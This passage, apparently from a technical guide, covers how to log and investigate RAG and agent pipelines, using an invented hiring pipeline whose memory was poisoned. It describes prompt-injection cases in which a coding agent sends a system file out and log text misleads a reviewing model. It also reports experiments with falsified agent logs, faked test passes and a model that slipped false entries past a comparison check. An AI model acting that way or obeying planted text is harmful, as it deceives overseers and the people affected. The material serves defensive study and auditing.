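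The recorder also needs a hook just before the model call, to record the final context. An investigator can compare that record with the search hook's to work out what the framework left out.

The main drawback of this kind of monitoring is maintenance. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls it brittle because developers have to keep updating it as frameworks change. It is also easy to bypass. If an agent runs a shell command, the hook may record the command but none of the files that the resulting program reads. A script that calls the model directly also bypasses the framework's hooks.

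### A proxy in front of the model or tools

A proxy is a server that passes requests from the pipeline to another service and can keep a copy. Placed in front of the model, it records the context as the pipeline sent it, after any trimming, along with the reply. It works with any framework and does not distinguish between explicit and implicit retrieval. On 2 April it would have captured the exact words of `memory-311`.

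But the proxy receives that context as plain text. Unless the pipeline attaches identifiers, the saved text doesn't show which passage came from which document, how well it matched the query, or what the framework left out. The employer could search the saved text for known chunks, which works if the framework inserted them word for word but not if it summarized them in new words.

A proxy placed in front of the tools can record their arguments and results, including pages fetched from the web. It misses tools that run inside the agent's own program because their calls never cross the network.

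Each of the employer's 240,000 monthly model calls would have to pass through the extra server. The employer must also decide whether screening stops when that server fails or continues without a record. If screening continues, the pipeline should at least log when the gap began and ended, so that nobody later assumes that nothing was retrieved during that time.

### The document or vector store

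The store that holds the knowledge base finds chunks by comparing vectors, which are numerical representations of their meaning. Logging at the store captures every search, whether it comes from the main agent, a sub-agent or a forgotten script. The store also has details that a model proxy lacks, such as chunk identifiers, match scores and the state of the index. Its logs are the best place to find every search that returned `chunk-512-3`.

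The store can't record whether a returned chunk reached a model. It can record which applicant a search was for only if the caller includes the trace identifier. If the pipeline caches search results, later screenings can receive the false paragraph without a new search, so the cache needs its own log.

A store log also covers only one source. Web pages, emails and tool results never pass through the hiring knowledge base, and the agent's memories may be in a separate database. If each search produces one entry with eight identifiers, the employer must keep 240,000 entries a month for the knowledge base alone.

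### The operating system

The operating system handles every file, program and network connection on a machine, so a recorder there doesn't depend on the agent's framework to report anything. AgentSight uses eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the core of the operating system. AgentSight attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, so it can copy prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. It also records when the agent or any program the agent started opens a file, launches another program or makes a connection.

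AgentSight then connects the model's replies with the machine's actions. It traces the chain of programs back to the agent, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matches file names, web addresses or commands in the reply against those actions. Finally, a second language model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, a coding agent followed a project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured everything from fetching the page to sending the file, and condensed 521 events into 37. The raw events alone would have been hard to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, a file deletion produces the same system event whether it follows from a user's request or from poisoned text.

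Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown on three jobs with the coding agent Claude Code:

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. This figure is rough because each job ran only three times with the recorder and three times without it, and a remote model's response time can easily vary by a second. The researchers also say their approach is more efficient than a proxy, but they didn't measure a proxy.

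For the hiring pipeline, this recorder, like a model proxy, captures the text of the prompt but no chunk identifiers. If the vector store runs on another machine, the recorder on the agent's machine can't observe the search. Matching by time would be unreliable when several screenings overlap. The employer also needs administrator rights on the machine, so this method can't be used for services that a vendor runs.

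The next table applies the five capture points to events in the invented pipeline. "Text only" means that the item's text is available but its identifier is not. The last row adds a script that one of the agent's tools might run.

| Event | Tool-call log | Framework hooks | Model proxy | Store log | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever fetches `chunk-512-3` | No | Yes | Text only | Yes | Text only |
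| Agent saves `memory-311` | Yes | Yes | Text only | Yes | Text only |
| Software loads `memory-311` | No | Yes | Text only | Yes | Text only |
| Software leaves out `memory-207` | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A tool's script reads an applicant's file | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Framework hooks capture the most retrieved text here, so the employer could start with them and check their record against the store logs. A search that appears in the store log but not in the hooks' record probably came from a component without a hook. The employer would need the operating-system recorder only on machines where agents can run scripts or shell commands.

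### Components that someone else runs

All five methods become weaker when part of the pipeline runs on a vendor's servers. With a hosted web search, for example, the vendor may pass the results to the model and return only an answer, some links and perhaps a few short snippets to the employer. The employer should save all of these with the time and, if the vendor provides it, the query. It can also download each linked page straight away, but should label that copy "fetched afterwards" because the vendor may have used an older copy of the page, or the site may serve different text to different visitors.

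Vendors can also add instructions that the employer never sees. A proxy on the employer's side copies what the employer sent, which may be only part of what the model read. If the vendor changes its instructions on 1 April, the employer's records won't show that the model's context changed. The employer can ask the vendor for a version number for these instructions and record it with each call. If the vendor won't provide one, the employer should record that this part of the context is unknown.

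The third problem is that some services drop or summarize older parts of a conversation on their own servers once it gets too long. The employer's log would then list items that the model didn't receive in full. The safest remedy is to keep requests below the length limit and do any shortening in the employer's own software, where a hook can record it.

Comparing token counts partly checks whether the model received the recorded text. The invented record for `call-0402` lists 5,700 tokens. If the model service reports 4,900 input tokens, 800 are missing, the length of two chunks. If it reports 6,300, the vendor may have added text. The employer has to count tokens the same way the service does, and some services may leave their own instructions out of the total, so a matching count doesn't prove that the model received the same text.

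Some vendors supply an audit log, which can fill part of the gap. The employer should find out whether the log is complete, as well as who legally controls it.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a log, but for months the log omitted some files that Copilot read. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found the problem on 4 July 2025 while testing a product feature that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how he asked Copilot to summarize a file and not link to it. Copilot gave him the summary, but the log did not show that it had opened the file. He first noticed this by accident, so ordinary users could have triggered it too.

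Accounts differ on what the log contained instead. Korman says it was empty, heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. An entry without a file name would at least show who used Copilot and when, but not what it read.

Korman doesn't explain the technical cause. Copilot may have built its list of files from the links in its answer rather than from the files it had opened. Whatever the cause, a log built from citations would fail the same way, so a recorder should record each item when a component reads it, before the model writes anything.

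Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, though his report's status was still "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. He asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the reply he quotes, Microsoft issues one when customers have to act to stay protected, and this fix would reach them automatically. After he objected that this was not the company's policy, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this reason fits the policy but disagrees with the policy.

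He says Microsoft told him on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. He published his findings on 19 August. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found the same fault a year earlier. According to heise online, Bargury presented it publicly at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. An organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may therefore have gaps in its records, and it can't count on a software fix to fill them in.

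The fix worked in at least one independent check. Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to find and summarize a document without linking to or citing it, and the audit record listed the files Copilot reviewed.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the record should now include each resource's identifier, name, location and type, what Copilot did with it, and whether that action succeeded. It also flags any prompt-injection attack detected in the resource. Prompts and replies appear only as message identifiers. The documented fields don't include the search query, the passages used or a content hash. If Copilot had read the false hiring note, the employer could learn from this record that Copilot opened the file, but not which paragraph reached the model or whether someone had edited the file since.

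### A test for coverage

To find such gaps before an incident, the employer can extend the earlier planted-note exercise to check that every component that reads the document leaves a record. The document needs a random string, which makes exact copies easy to find, and an invented fact, such as "the Tarnwick depot has eleven green doors", which someone can recognise even after a model has reworded it. If no copy of the pipeline is available for the test, the employer should at least use a made-up applicant.

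1. **List the components** that could read the document, including memory, sub-agents, tools, caches and hosted services.
2. **Plant the document by every route** that outside text can take, such as an upload, an email attachment and a web page.
3. **Ask each component a question that only the document can answer.** If the reply mentions eleven green doors, the component must have received the fact, whatever the log shows.
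4. **Compare the replies with the log.** A correct reply without a matching record reveals a blind spot. A record without a correct reply may mean that the framework dropped the text or the model ignored it. If there is neither, the document probably never reached the component, and the tester should try another question.
5. **Change the circumstances.** Ask for a summary without links, as Korman did. Make the context long enough to force trimming. Delete the document and ask again in a new session, to test whether the log shows the saved memory.
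6. **Open the record with an investigator's account** and check that it contains the right identifier, hash and text.

The last step matters because a record can exist without being usable. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes entries in Microsoft's compliance software that list the user, the time and the files but show no prompt. Either the text never reached the software, or the person looking lacks permission to read it. Bertram's method is to send one harmless, made-up prompt and then check the audit settings, the content collection policy, the viewer's permissions and the gaps that Microsoft documents as normal. Running this test in advance lets an employer find a missing permission before an applicant complains.

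A few successful tests are weak evidence that the log is complete. By the formula given earlier, a log that captured all 35 of 35 independent reads could still miss up to 10% of reads. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 380 reads with no missing record. The tester has to vary the wording, the type of file and the route rather than repeat the same question, because the Copilot gap depended on how the user phrased the request.

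The employer should also repeat the test after every software update and on a regular schedule, since a vendor can change a hosted service without notice. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's tool for building agents. In September 2025 the researchers reported that the tool wasn't logging four kinds of administrative action, including changes to how people share agents and sign in to them. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October, but later that month the tool was again failing to log two of the four consistently, and the problem remained in March 2026.

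## Storing the record: volume, changing sources, personal data and tampering

A complete log from March is little help with an applicant's complaint in April if the retrieved text is gone by then. The employer has to decide how much of that text to keep, in what form and for how long. Saving disk space is an obvious reason to keep little, so it makes sense to estimate how much space the text would take.

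*RAG-Systeme* (2025), a set of slides from a German data protection authority, estimates a token at about four characters. Each character of plain English text takes one byte, so a 400-token chunk takes about 1,600 bytes. In six months, the invented pipeline handles 120,000 screenings and retrieves 11.52 million chunks.

| What the employer stores for six months | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
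| Each retrieved chunk, once per call | 120,000 × 12 × 8 × 1,600 bytes | 18 GB |
| All retrieved text in every context, if each call resends the earlier chunks | 120,000 × 78 × 8 × 1,600 bytes | 120 GB |
| A 100-byte reference to each retrieved chunk | 11.52 million × 100 bytes | 1.2 GB, plus one copy of each chunk version |

The 78 in the second row is 1 + 2 + ... + 12, because the first call contains one set of eight chunks, the second contains two, and so on up to the twelfth, which contains all twelve.

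The extra copies in the last row take little space. If the knowledge base has 50,000 chunks and staff revise each once, the 100,000 versions take 160 MB. Listing every resent chunk again in the record of each later call would increase the storage for references to 7.5 GB. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured 512 bytes per event for a log that includes its own tamper protection. At that size, the 26 spans per screening add 1.6 GB in total.

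Even 120 GB fits on an ordinary laptop, so the cost of storage doesn't justify an employer discarding its retrieved text. Privacy and security are better reasons to keep less.

That estimate applies only to text, though. If each applicant sends a 2 MB scan of a CV, one copy per screening takes 240 GB, and one copy per model call takes 2.9 TB. Half-hour interview recordings at telephone quality would take about 1.7 TB. Even plain text would take nearly 6 TB if each call had a million-token context.

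Saving repeated copies of the same log can also multiply the storage required. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, kept a second record of agents' runs to check the first. The second record took up 2.78 times the space of the original records, when 1.08 times would have been enough, because two of the agent programs rewrote their whole log file at every step and the researchers kept each rewrite.

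### When the source changes

The 1.2 GB option relies on references, which are useless once the text behind them is gone. After 20 March, `chunk-512-3` no longer points to any text because the editor deleted the note. Editing a document or splitting it differently causes the same problem. If engineers change the splitting software to cut passages of 600 tokens instead of 400, the third chunk of a surviving document may contain different text under the same identifier. The hash in the log would reveal the change, but nobody can recover the old text from a hash.

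Repeating a search does not reliably show what it returned the first time. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) built an index of about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and saved the top 50 results for each. They then added about 1,980 documents and reran the queries. On average, about 80% of the original results were still in the top 50. With one common type of index, the share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the query.

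The old results that remained kept their original order, so the new documents had only pushed some of the others off the list. A poisoned chunk that ranked last of eight on 5 March could therefore drop out of a repeated search just because colleagues had since added more guidance.

Switching to a new embedding model (the software that turns text into the vectors the search compares) makes a bigger difference. Wang and Tallent ran three embedding models on the same 5,000 documents, and any two had only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results in common. An unchanged setup can return identical results every time. A repeated search is therefore good evidence of what the original search returned if the employer has kept the old index and embedding model, and weak evidence otherwise.

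### Three ways to keep the old text

The simplest method is to write the full text into every log entry. Investigators can then read the entry even if every other system has changed. But this also duplicates the text, so an applicant's CV could end up in a dozen entries per screening, in the backups of those entries, and in any tool that staff use to search them. If the applicant asks the employer to delete the CV, somebody has to find every copy.

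Versioned snapshots save the whole knowledge base at intervals, and each log entry records which snapshot was current. A snapshot includes the documents that the search did not return, so engineers can rebuild the index and rerun the search over the same collection. But it misses anything added and deleted between two save dates. If the employer takes a snapshot on the first of each month, it has no copy of a note that someone uploaded on 3 March and an editor deleted on 20 March. Saving a new version at every write closes this gap, as long as no write bypasses the versioning software. Snapshots of the knowledge base also leave out web pages, emails and tool results.

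Content-addressed storage uses a text's hash as its address. Identical texts share an address, so the store needs only one copy of a chunk however many screenings retrieve it. An edited chunk gets a new address, and an investigator can check that a text is unchanged by hashing it again. Kainan and Hershman require at least this kind of storage for the session logs that their signed statements cite.

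Storing each text only once makes thousands of log entries depend on a single copy. A routine clean-up that removes texts no current document uses would delete the false paragraph soon after 20 March and break every entry that refers to it. The clean-up software therefore has to check the log before it deletes anything. The space savings also disappear when texts differ trivially, as they do when a web page prints the current time.

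For the hiring pipeline, content-addressed copies of every chunk, memory and tool result would provide most of what the employer needs to reconstruct a poisoning. A stored chunk doesn't show why the search picked it, so the employer should also keep a snapshot of the index from before each rebuild.

### Personal data and secrets

Much of the text in this pipeline is about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. An investigator would prefer to keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which text will turn out to be poisoned.

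Applicants can also ask the employer to erase their data. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a log of agents' actions that nobody can alter undetected, and points out that erasure requests conflict with a log whose entries are never removed. A legal duty to keep logs may override these requests in some cases, though Zhang leaves the full legal analysis open.

The ranking call of 2 April had summaries of six applicants in its context. If one applicant asks for a copy of the data held about them, the employer has to pick out that person's part of the record and leave the other five applicants' data out of the copy.

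Logs can also spread secrets. If a tool sends a password in its arguments, or a recruiter has typed one into a note, the recorder copies it into the log, where engineers who have no permission to open the original file may be able to read it.

One remedy is to store the log separately from the contents it describes. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each log record has a fixed size and contains details such as the time, the tool's name and a hash of the contents. The contents are encrypted and stored elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys.

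Encrypting the events slows the investigator, who cannot search encrypted text for a suspicious phrase and has to request keys before knowing which events matter. Chunk identifiers and hashes should therefore stay outside the encrypted part. The software derives the event keys from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can decrypt every event in that batch.

Encryption also offers a way to delete data from a log that nobody can edit. If the employer destroys the key, the encrypted text stays in place but becomes unreadable, and the hashes around it still match. Zhang proposes a separate key for each person or other entity but has not yet built this feature.

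In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, deleting one event's key has no effect, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. The employer would have to destroy the batch key. With 100 events per batch, that would make nearly four screenings unreadable unless the employer first re-encrypted the events it wanted to keep. A key per applicant suits hiring better. It is unsettled whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

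Destroying a key also destroys evidence, and so does losing one by accident. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which outside services issue encrypted receipts for an agent's actions. An owner who loses the private key can no longer read any past receipt. The employer can limit the damage by not encrypting shared material with an applicant's key. The false paragraph on certificates is not about any applicant, so the employer should encrypt it with a different key from the one used for the CV in the same context. The employer can then erase the applicant's data without losing the trail to the note.

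A third remedy is to hash the full text first and redact it afterwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, handles old data this way. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted contents but keeps the log's rows, so the links between them still work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires any retention policy to preserve enough of the chain for someone to verify it. An investigator who reads a redacted entry knows that an item existed and when, and can confirm its text if someone else produces a copy. Without a copy, the redacted text is lost, and that may include the poison itself if the redaction software mistook it for personal data.

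Hashes can leak personal data too. Someone who suspects that a redacted field contained a particular phone number can hash that number and compare the results. Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the readable text, so this check still works after the employer has destroyed the encryption key. Zhang would hash the encrypted text, which prevents the check. But identical chunks would then usually have different hashes, so the employer could no longer use a hash to find every screening that received the false paragraph. A sensible compromise is to use ordinary hashes for the knowledge base and hashes that also depend on a secret key for applicants' data.

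### When the poison outlasts the log

A log entry's retention period usually starts when the software writes the entry. A poisoned memory has no retention period, so it can remain in use long after the log of its creation has expired.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented trade over nine days. On Day 1, a trading agent reads an altered headline and stores the belief that a company's outlook is good. It buys shares on Day 3 and Day 5, and a loss prompts a review on Day 9. If the log kept entries for only seven days, the entry for the headline would have expired before the review began.

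Longer retention only postpones the problem. Suppose nobody had complained about the April shortlist and the invented employer had not hired for logistics again until the autumn. The table shows what happens to the entries for 5 March, when the agent read the false paragraph and saved `memory-311`, with log retention of 30 days and of six months, the minimum in the AI Act.

| Date | Event | Entries in 30-day log | Entries in six-month log |
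|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Agent reads the paragraph and saves the memory | Kept | Kept |
| 20 March | Editor deletes the note | Kept | Kept |
| 4 April | 30-day period ends | Deleted | Kept |
| 5 September | Six-month period ends | Deleted | Deleted |
| 12 October | Pipeline loads the memory for a new logistics role | Deleted | Deleted |
| 2 November | Rejected applicant complains | Deleted | Deleted |

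In November the log still shows that the ranking call loaded `memory-311` on 12 October, but the record of where that memory came from is gone, and the note disappeared in March. The investigator could read the false rule but could not tell whether it came from an attacker, a careless colleague or the model's own mistake.

No published test has followed a poisoned memory through a real retention period, but the available experiments suggest that the autumn scenario is realistic. Pulipaka and colleagues combined the rates at which a planted memory was saved, retrieved and used. They found that the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. These tests used new conversations but did not wait for months to pass. However, the software selects memories by their relevance to the task, not their date,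 so it can still retrieve an old memory when a related subject comes up.

The employer could fix this by keeping the record of a memory's origin for as long as the memory itself exists, plus the full retention period for the last output that used it. Alternatively, the software could delete each memory before its write record expires, but the agent would lose some useful memories.

Either retention rule has to cover copies, because a false rule can be copied from an expiring entry into a new one, which has its own identifier and starts a new retention period. If the write record for the new entry lists only its immediate parent, the false rule can't be traced to its source after the parent's record expires. The software should either keep the parent's record longer or copy the original source's identifier and hash into the new record. Neither option requires the employer to keep the CV that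 was in the context on 5 March, so records of origin can be kept longer without also keeping applicants' data longer.

### Hash chains, signatures and write-once storage

Routine data cleanup can erase the record, but someone may also want to alter it. The contractor might do so to hide the upload, or a manager might do so to hide how many applicants the employer had wrongly rejected.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so that the hash of entry *i* is

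```
h(i) = H( entry(i), h(i-1) )
```

where *H* is the function that computes the hash. For the invented employer, three entries might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
1  save memory-311     previous 0000   hash 8c1e
2  delete note-512     previous 8c1e   hash 47ba
3  load memory-311     previous 47ba   hash e290
```

If someone edits entry 1, its hash is no longer `8c1e` and no longer matches the one stored in entry 2. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash too. This is easy for anyone who controls the whole log, so the employer should regularly give the latest hash to someone else, whose copy will not match a recalculated chain.

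Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted events at ten positions, and the chain alone was enough to detect the change at nine of them. It failed for the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. Sealing the events in batches of 100 made this change detectable too. They also created a second, false version of the log. Neither the chain nor the batches exposed it, because each version was consistent in itself. It was detectable only by comparison with hashes they had published on a blockchain.

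The batches use a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until one hash remains, the root. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the employer needs to show only that entry and one neighbouring hash per level. For a log of 10,000 entries, Zhang's proofs contain 14 hashes and take 448 bytes. The employer could use such a proof to show a court one entry from a disputed screening without disclosing anyone else's.

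Zhang's system, PunkGo, does this for agents that run on a person's own computer. Zhang argues that people have a "right to history", meaning a complete and verifiable record of what agents did on their hardware. An agent submits each action to a separate program, the kernel, the only component that can add to the log. When Zhang bypassed the kernel in one test and edited a stored event, the proof for that event failed.

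PunkGo records about 400 actions a second, far more than the employer's 520,000 spans a month require. But it gets slower as the log grows, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries. The employer's log would reach that size in under a week. PunkGo also doesn't log actions that the kernel blocks. If the false memory led an agent to try to change a file outside its permissions, an investigator would probably want to know about the attempt. Zhang says developers could add logging of blocked actions as an option.

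A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer's software calculates a code from the text and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In Kainan and Hershman's format, one signature protects all the cited session logs because it covers their hashes. If the employer later deletes a log because it contains personal data, the signed statement still shows which model and tools the session used and who was accountable.

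The signature does not stop anyone from deleting the statement. Kainan and Hershman therefore add a gate, which blocks a result if its statement is missing or a cited log does not match. The hiring pipeline could likewise block any shortlist without a valid statement.

Write-once storage can prevent anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The employer should store only hashes and encrypted text there, and keep the keys elsewhere. Otherwise it could not carry out an erasure request until that date.

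Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. They recommend a public blockchain only for disputes between parties that haven't agreed on a neutral third party. At the fees they assume, publishing a hash for every 100 events on a low-cost chain would cost the employer about $72 for six months. The employer could also use a timestamping service or send the hashes to an outside auditor.

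How often it does so determines how much history an intruder could rewrite. At the pipeline's average rate, 100 events take about eight minutes. Entries written after an intruder takes over the recorder's machine can't be trusted, whatever the schedule.

### Missing and false entries in an intact log

All these methods can show that nobody changed an entry after a certain time, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything.

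Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with Aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made the software write false records during the run. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false entries afterwards.

Logs can also have gaps when no one has interfered with them. The researchers ran another program, SWE-agent, as released, and in 19 of 28 runs with one model, its log lacked tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent had rejected the replies containing those calls, often because a reply contained several calls at once, and had recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

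A careful reader is unlikely to notice that a record has been altered. The most accurate of three models tested flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the intact ones. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the intact ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better analysis of the same log can't solve the problem of omitted entries. Suppose an agent's log contains two emails, both with a person's approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be identical in either case, with valid signatures and hashes, so no method that reads only this log can determine whether a person approved every email.

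However, a single contrary record can disprove such a claim. In Zhao's invented case, the mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log has only three. That reveals a gap, although the fourth email may have come from a person who shared the account. To assure applicants that the false paragraph reached only the screenings in its log, the employer also needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the vector store's search log.

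Dai and colleagues tested how well a second record can reveal tampering with an agent's own log. The second record captured the traffic between the agent software and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. They compared the two records to find entries that were missing from the agent's log or invented in it. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

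A model that knew the comparison's rules got false entries past it in all 35 attempts that reused genuine sentences from the same record. A one-line fix stopped these attempts but caused two false alarms among 21 clean records from another program. The tests covered only five agent programs and tasks of at most seven minutes. Still, the comparison provides much stronger evidence than a hash chain can, because the second record doesn't depend on the first being true.

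Copying the model's traffic is not always enough to detect tampering. In another experiment, the software changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log, so the traffic also contained the false results. The record of which programs had run exposed the falsification in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change.

The agent must not have write access to any of these records, because an agent that can open its own log can follow an instruction in poisoned text to delete the evidence. It must not have access to the signing key either, because it could use the key to sign a false version. Kainan and Hershman keep both the log store and the key out of reach of the agent's tools. Dai and colleagues used separate database accounts for their recorders and blocked every network route except the one through the recorder. No outside connection succeeded in any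 of the 84 runs.

Restricting write access does not ensure that log entries are accurate. PunkGo's kernel, for instance, records the result an agent reports without checking whether the action happened. Ren and colleagues rank evidence by its distance from the agent, with the agent's own explanation at the bottom and confirmation from an exchange or broker near the top. In their invented example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. In the hiring pipeline, the closest equivalent to the broker's statement is the email provider's copy of a rejection letter.

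PunkGo does not protect the log from anyone with full control of the computer, including an administrator, who could stop the kernel and rebuild the log. The employer can reduce this risk by putting a team that does not run the hiring pipeline in charge of the recorder, and by having an outside party hold the latest hash.

### Reading the log safely

If a log preserves the exact text of a poisoned note, that text can also poison a language model later used to search or summarize the log.

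*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines this risk in security teams, which increasingly use models to sort through their logs. Attackers write many of the fields in those logs, for example through the web requests they send. An attacker could use one of these fields to insert a line that pretends to come from an administrator and instructs the model to treat the event as harmless.

An attacker often needs no special access to put text into a log. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark for agents that find and fix software faults, points out that error messages usually repeat the input that caused the error, so any user who can trigger an error can place text where the agent will read it. The benchmark's agent can also run commands, so a planted instruction could cause it to run one as well as distort a summary. Text from an applicant's CV could reach the hiring pipeline's error log in the same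 way.

The employer should treat logged text as untrusted, even if its hashes match. The viewer for human investigators should show this text as plain text, without working links or formatting, and clearly separate it from fields that the recorder wrote, such as the time and the account. A model that helps with the investigation should have no tools that can change files, send messages or save memories. An investigator should check the model's summary against the original entries, especially if the model calls something harmless.

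The log store also has to be kept out of the pipeline's searches. Otherwise, the retriever can return the log's copy of the paragraph that the editor deleted on 20 March.

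## Tracing a wrong output back to the poisoned text

The rejected applicant who complains on 18 April knows only the outcome. To get from the complaint to the text behind it, an investigator at the invented employer takes five steps:

1. Find the run that produced the disputed output.
2. Recover the context of the model call that wrote it.
3. List the texts in that context that could have caused the error.
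4. Rank them by how much they contributed.
5. Remove the top suspect, run the call again and see whether the error goes away.

With the records described so far, the first three steps are quick. The investigator uses the applicant's name to find `shortlist-8812`, then follows the shortlist to `call-0402`, whose context has 17 items. The investigator reads the standing instructions and the recruiter's request, finds nothing odd, and has 15 items left to check: one memory, eight chunks and six applicant summaries.

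The complaint also has to become a testable statement. "The process was unfair" is too vague, but anyone can check whether a new run also ranks candidate D, who has the certificate, above candidate A, who has six years in the job.

Fifteen short texts total about 5,000 tokens, so a person could read them all and might well notice a memory about certificates. Ranking software is more useful when the context is tens of thousands of words long, or when the false text looks like ordinary guidance.

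### Supplied text and used text

A text's presence in the context doesn't prove that it influenced the answer, because the model may have answered from its training. Wrong answers are also common without poison. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a RAG system got between 6% and 20% of test questions wrong across five question sets before any attack. The invented employer's model might likewise overrate certificates without any memory causing it to.

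One check is to ask the question again without any retrieved text. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the answer probably came from its training. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 100 wrong answers that poisoning had not caused from each set of questions, and correctly identified 97% of them.

As with the alarm on retrievals, if attacks are rare, most of the errors this check doesn't clear may have other causes. If poison caused 10 of 1,000 reported errors, the check would clear about 960 of the other 990 and leave 30, so at least three out of four remaining errors would be unrelated to poisoning.

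The check can also clear a poisoned text by mistake. If the poison repeats an error that the model tends to make anyway, the model can give the same wrong answer without the poison, even if the poison made that answer far more likely. The 97% figure doesn't cover such cases.

### Asking a model about each text

The simplest way to rank candidates is to have a language model judge them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics that does this. It starts with the question and the wrong answer, and then works through a loop:

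1. Retrieve the five texts that best match the question.
2. Show each one separately to a language model, along with the question and the wrong answer. Ask whether the text tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. Set aside every text that gets a "yes" and search again, so that the next-best texts move up.
4. Stop once five texts have received a "no".

The repeated search matters because an attacker may plant more texts than one search returns.

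The researchers tested RAGForensics on three standard sets of factual questions: Natural Questions (from Google searches), MS-MARCO (from Bing searches) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). They planted five poisoned texts per question, used three kinds of attack, and collected 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. It did about as well with up to 40 poisoned texts per question.

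They also asked the answering model which texts it had used. When the poison consisted of false statements, its answers missed 17% to 33% of the poisoned texts, which is another reason to treat a model's account of its own sources as a lead to check.

Attackers who know about RAGForensics can try to fool the judging model. In one test, each poisoned text ended with a claim that it supported the correct answer, and in another, each text contained the correct answer. The miss rate stayed below 5% in both tests.

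RAGForensics did far worse against four other attacks, which make an assistant refuse to answer. In tests on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, it missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned texts. These results come from the study that introduced the no-text check, which has the same lead author as RAGForensics. The judging model has to read the poisoned texts, and the instructions in them misled it too.

### Scoring each text by probability

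RAGOrigin, the method proposed in *Who Taught the Lie?*, replaces the judge's verdict on each text with three measurements. It first sets how far down the search results to look. It ranks the whole knowledge base by similarity to the question, then runs the question with each successive group of five texts as the context. A second model checks whether each reply matches the wrong answer. The search stops when half of the groups tested so far have failed to reproduce the error. If only the first group reproduces it, the search stops after ten texts.

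Each text *u* in that range then receives three scores:

- ES(*u*) is the similarity between the text's vector and the question's vector.
- SC(*u*) measures how well a small open model can predict the question after reading the text.
- GC(*u*) measures how well the same model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

The last two are average log-probabilities per token. Suppose the wrong answer has two tokens. After a poisoned text, the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so GC is (ln 0.8 + ln 0.9) / 2, or about -0.16. After a harmless text, it gives them 0.05 and 0.3, and GC is about -2.1. The higher score points to the poisoned text.

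The three scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin standardises each one (it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation) and takes the average:

```
RS(u) = ( ES'(u) + SC'(u) + GC'(u) ) / 3
```

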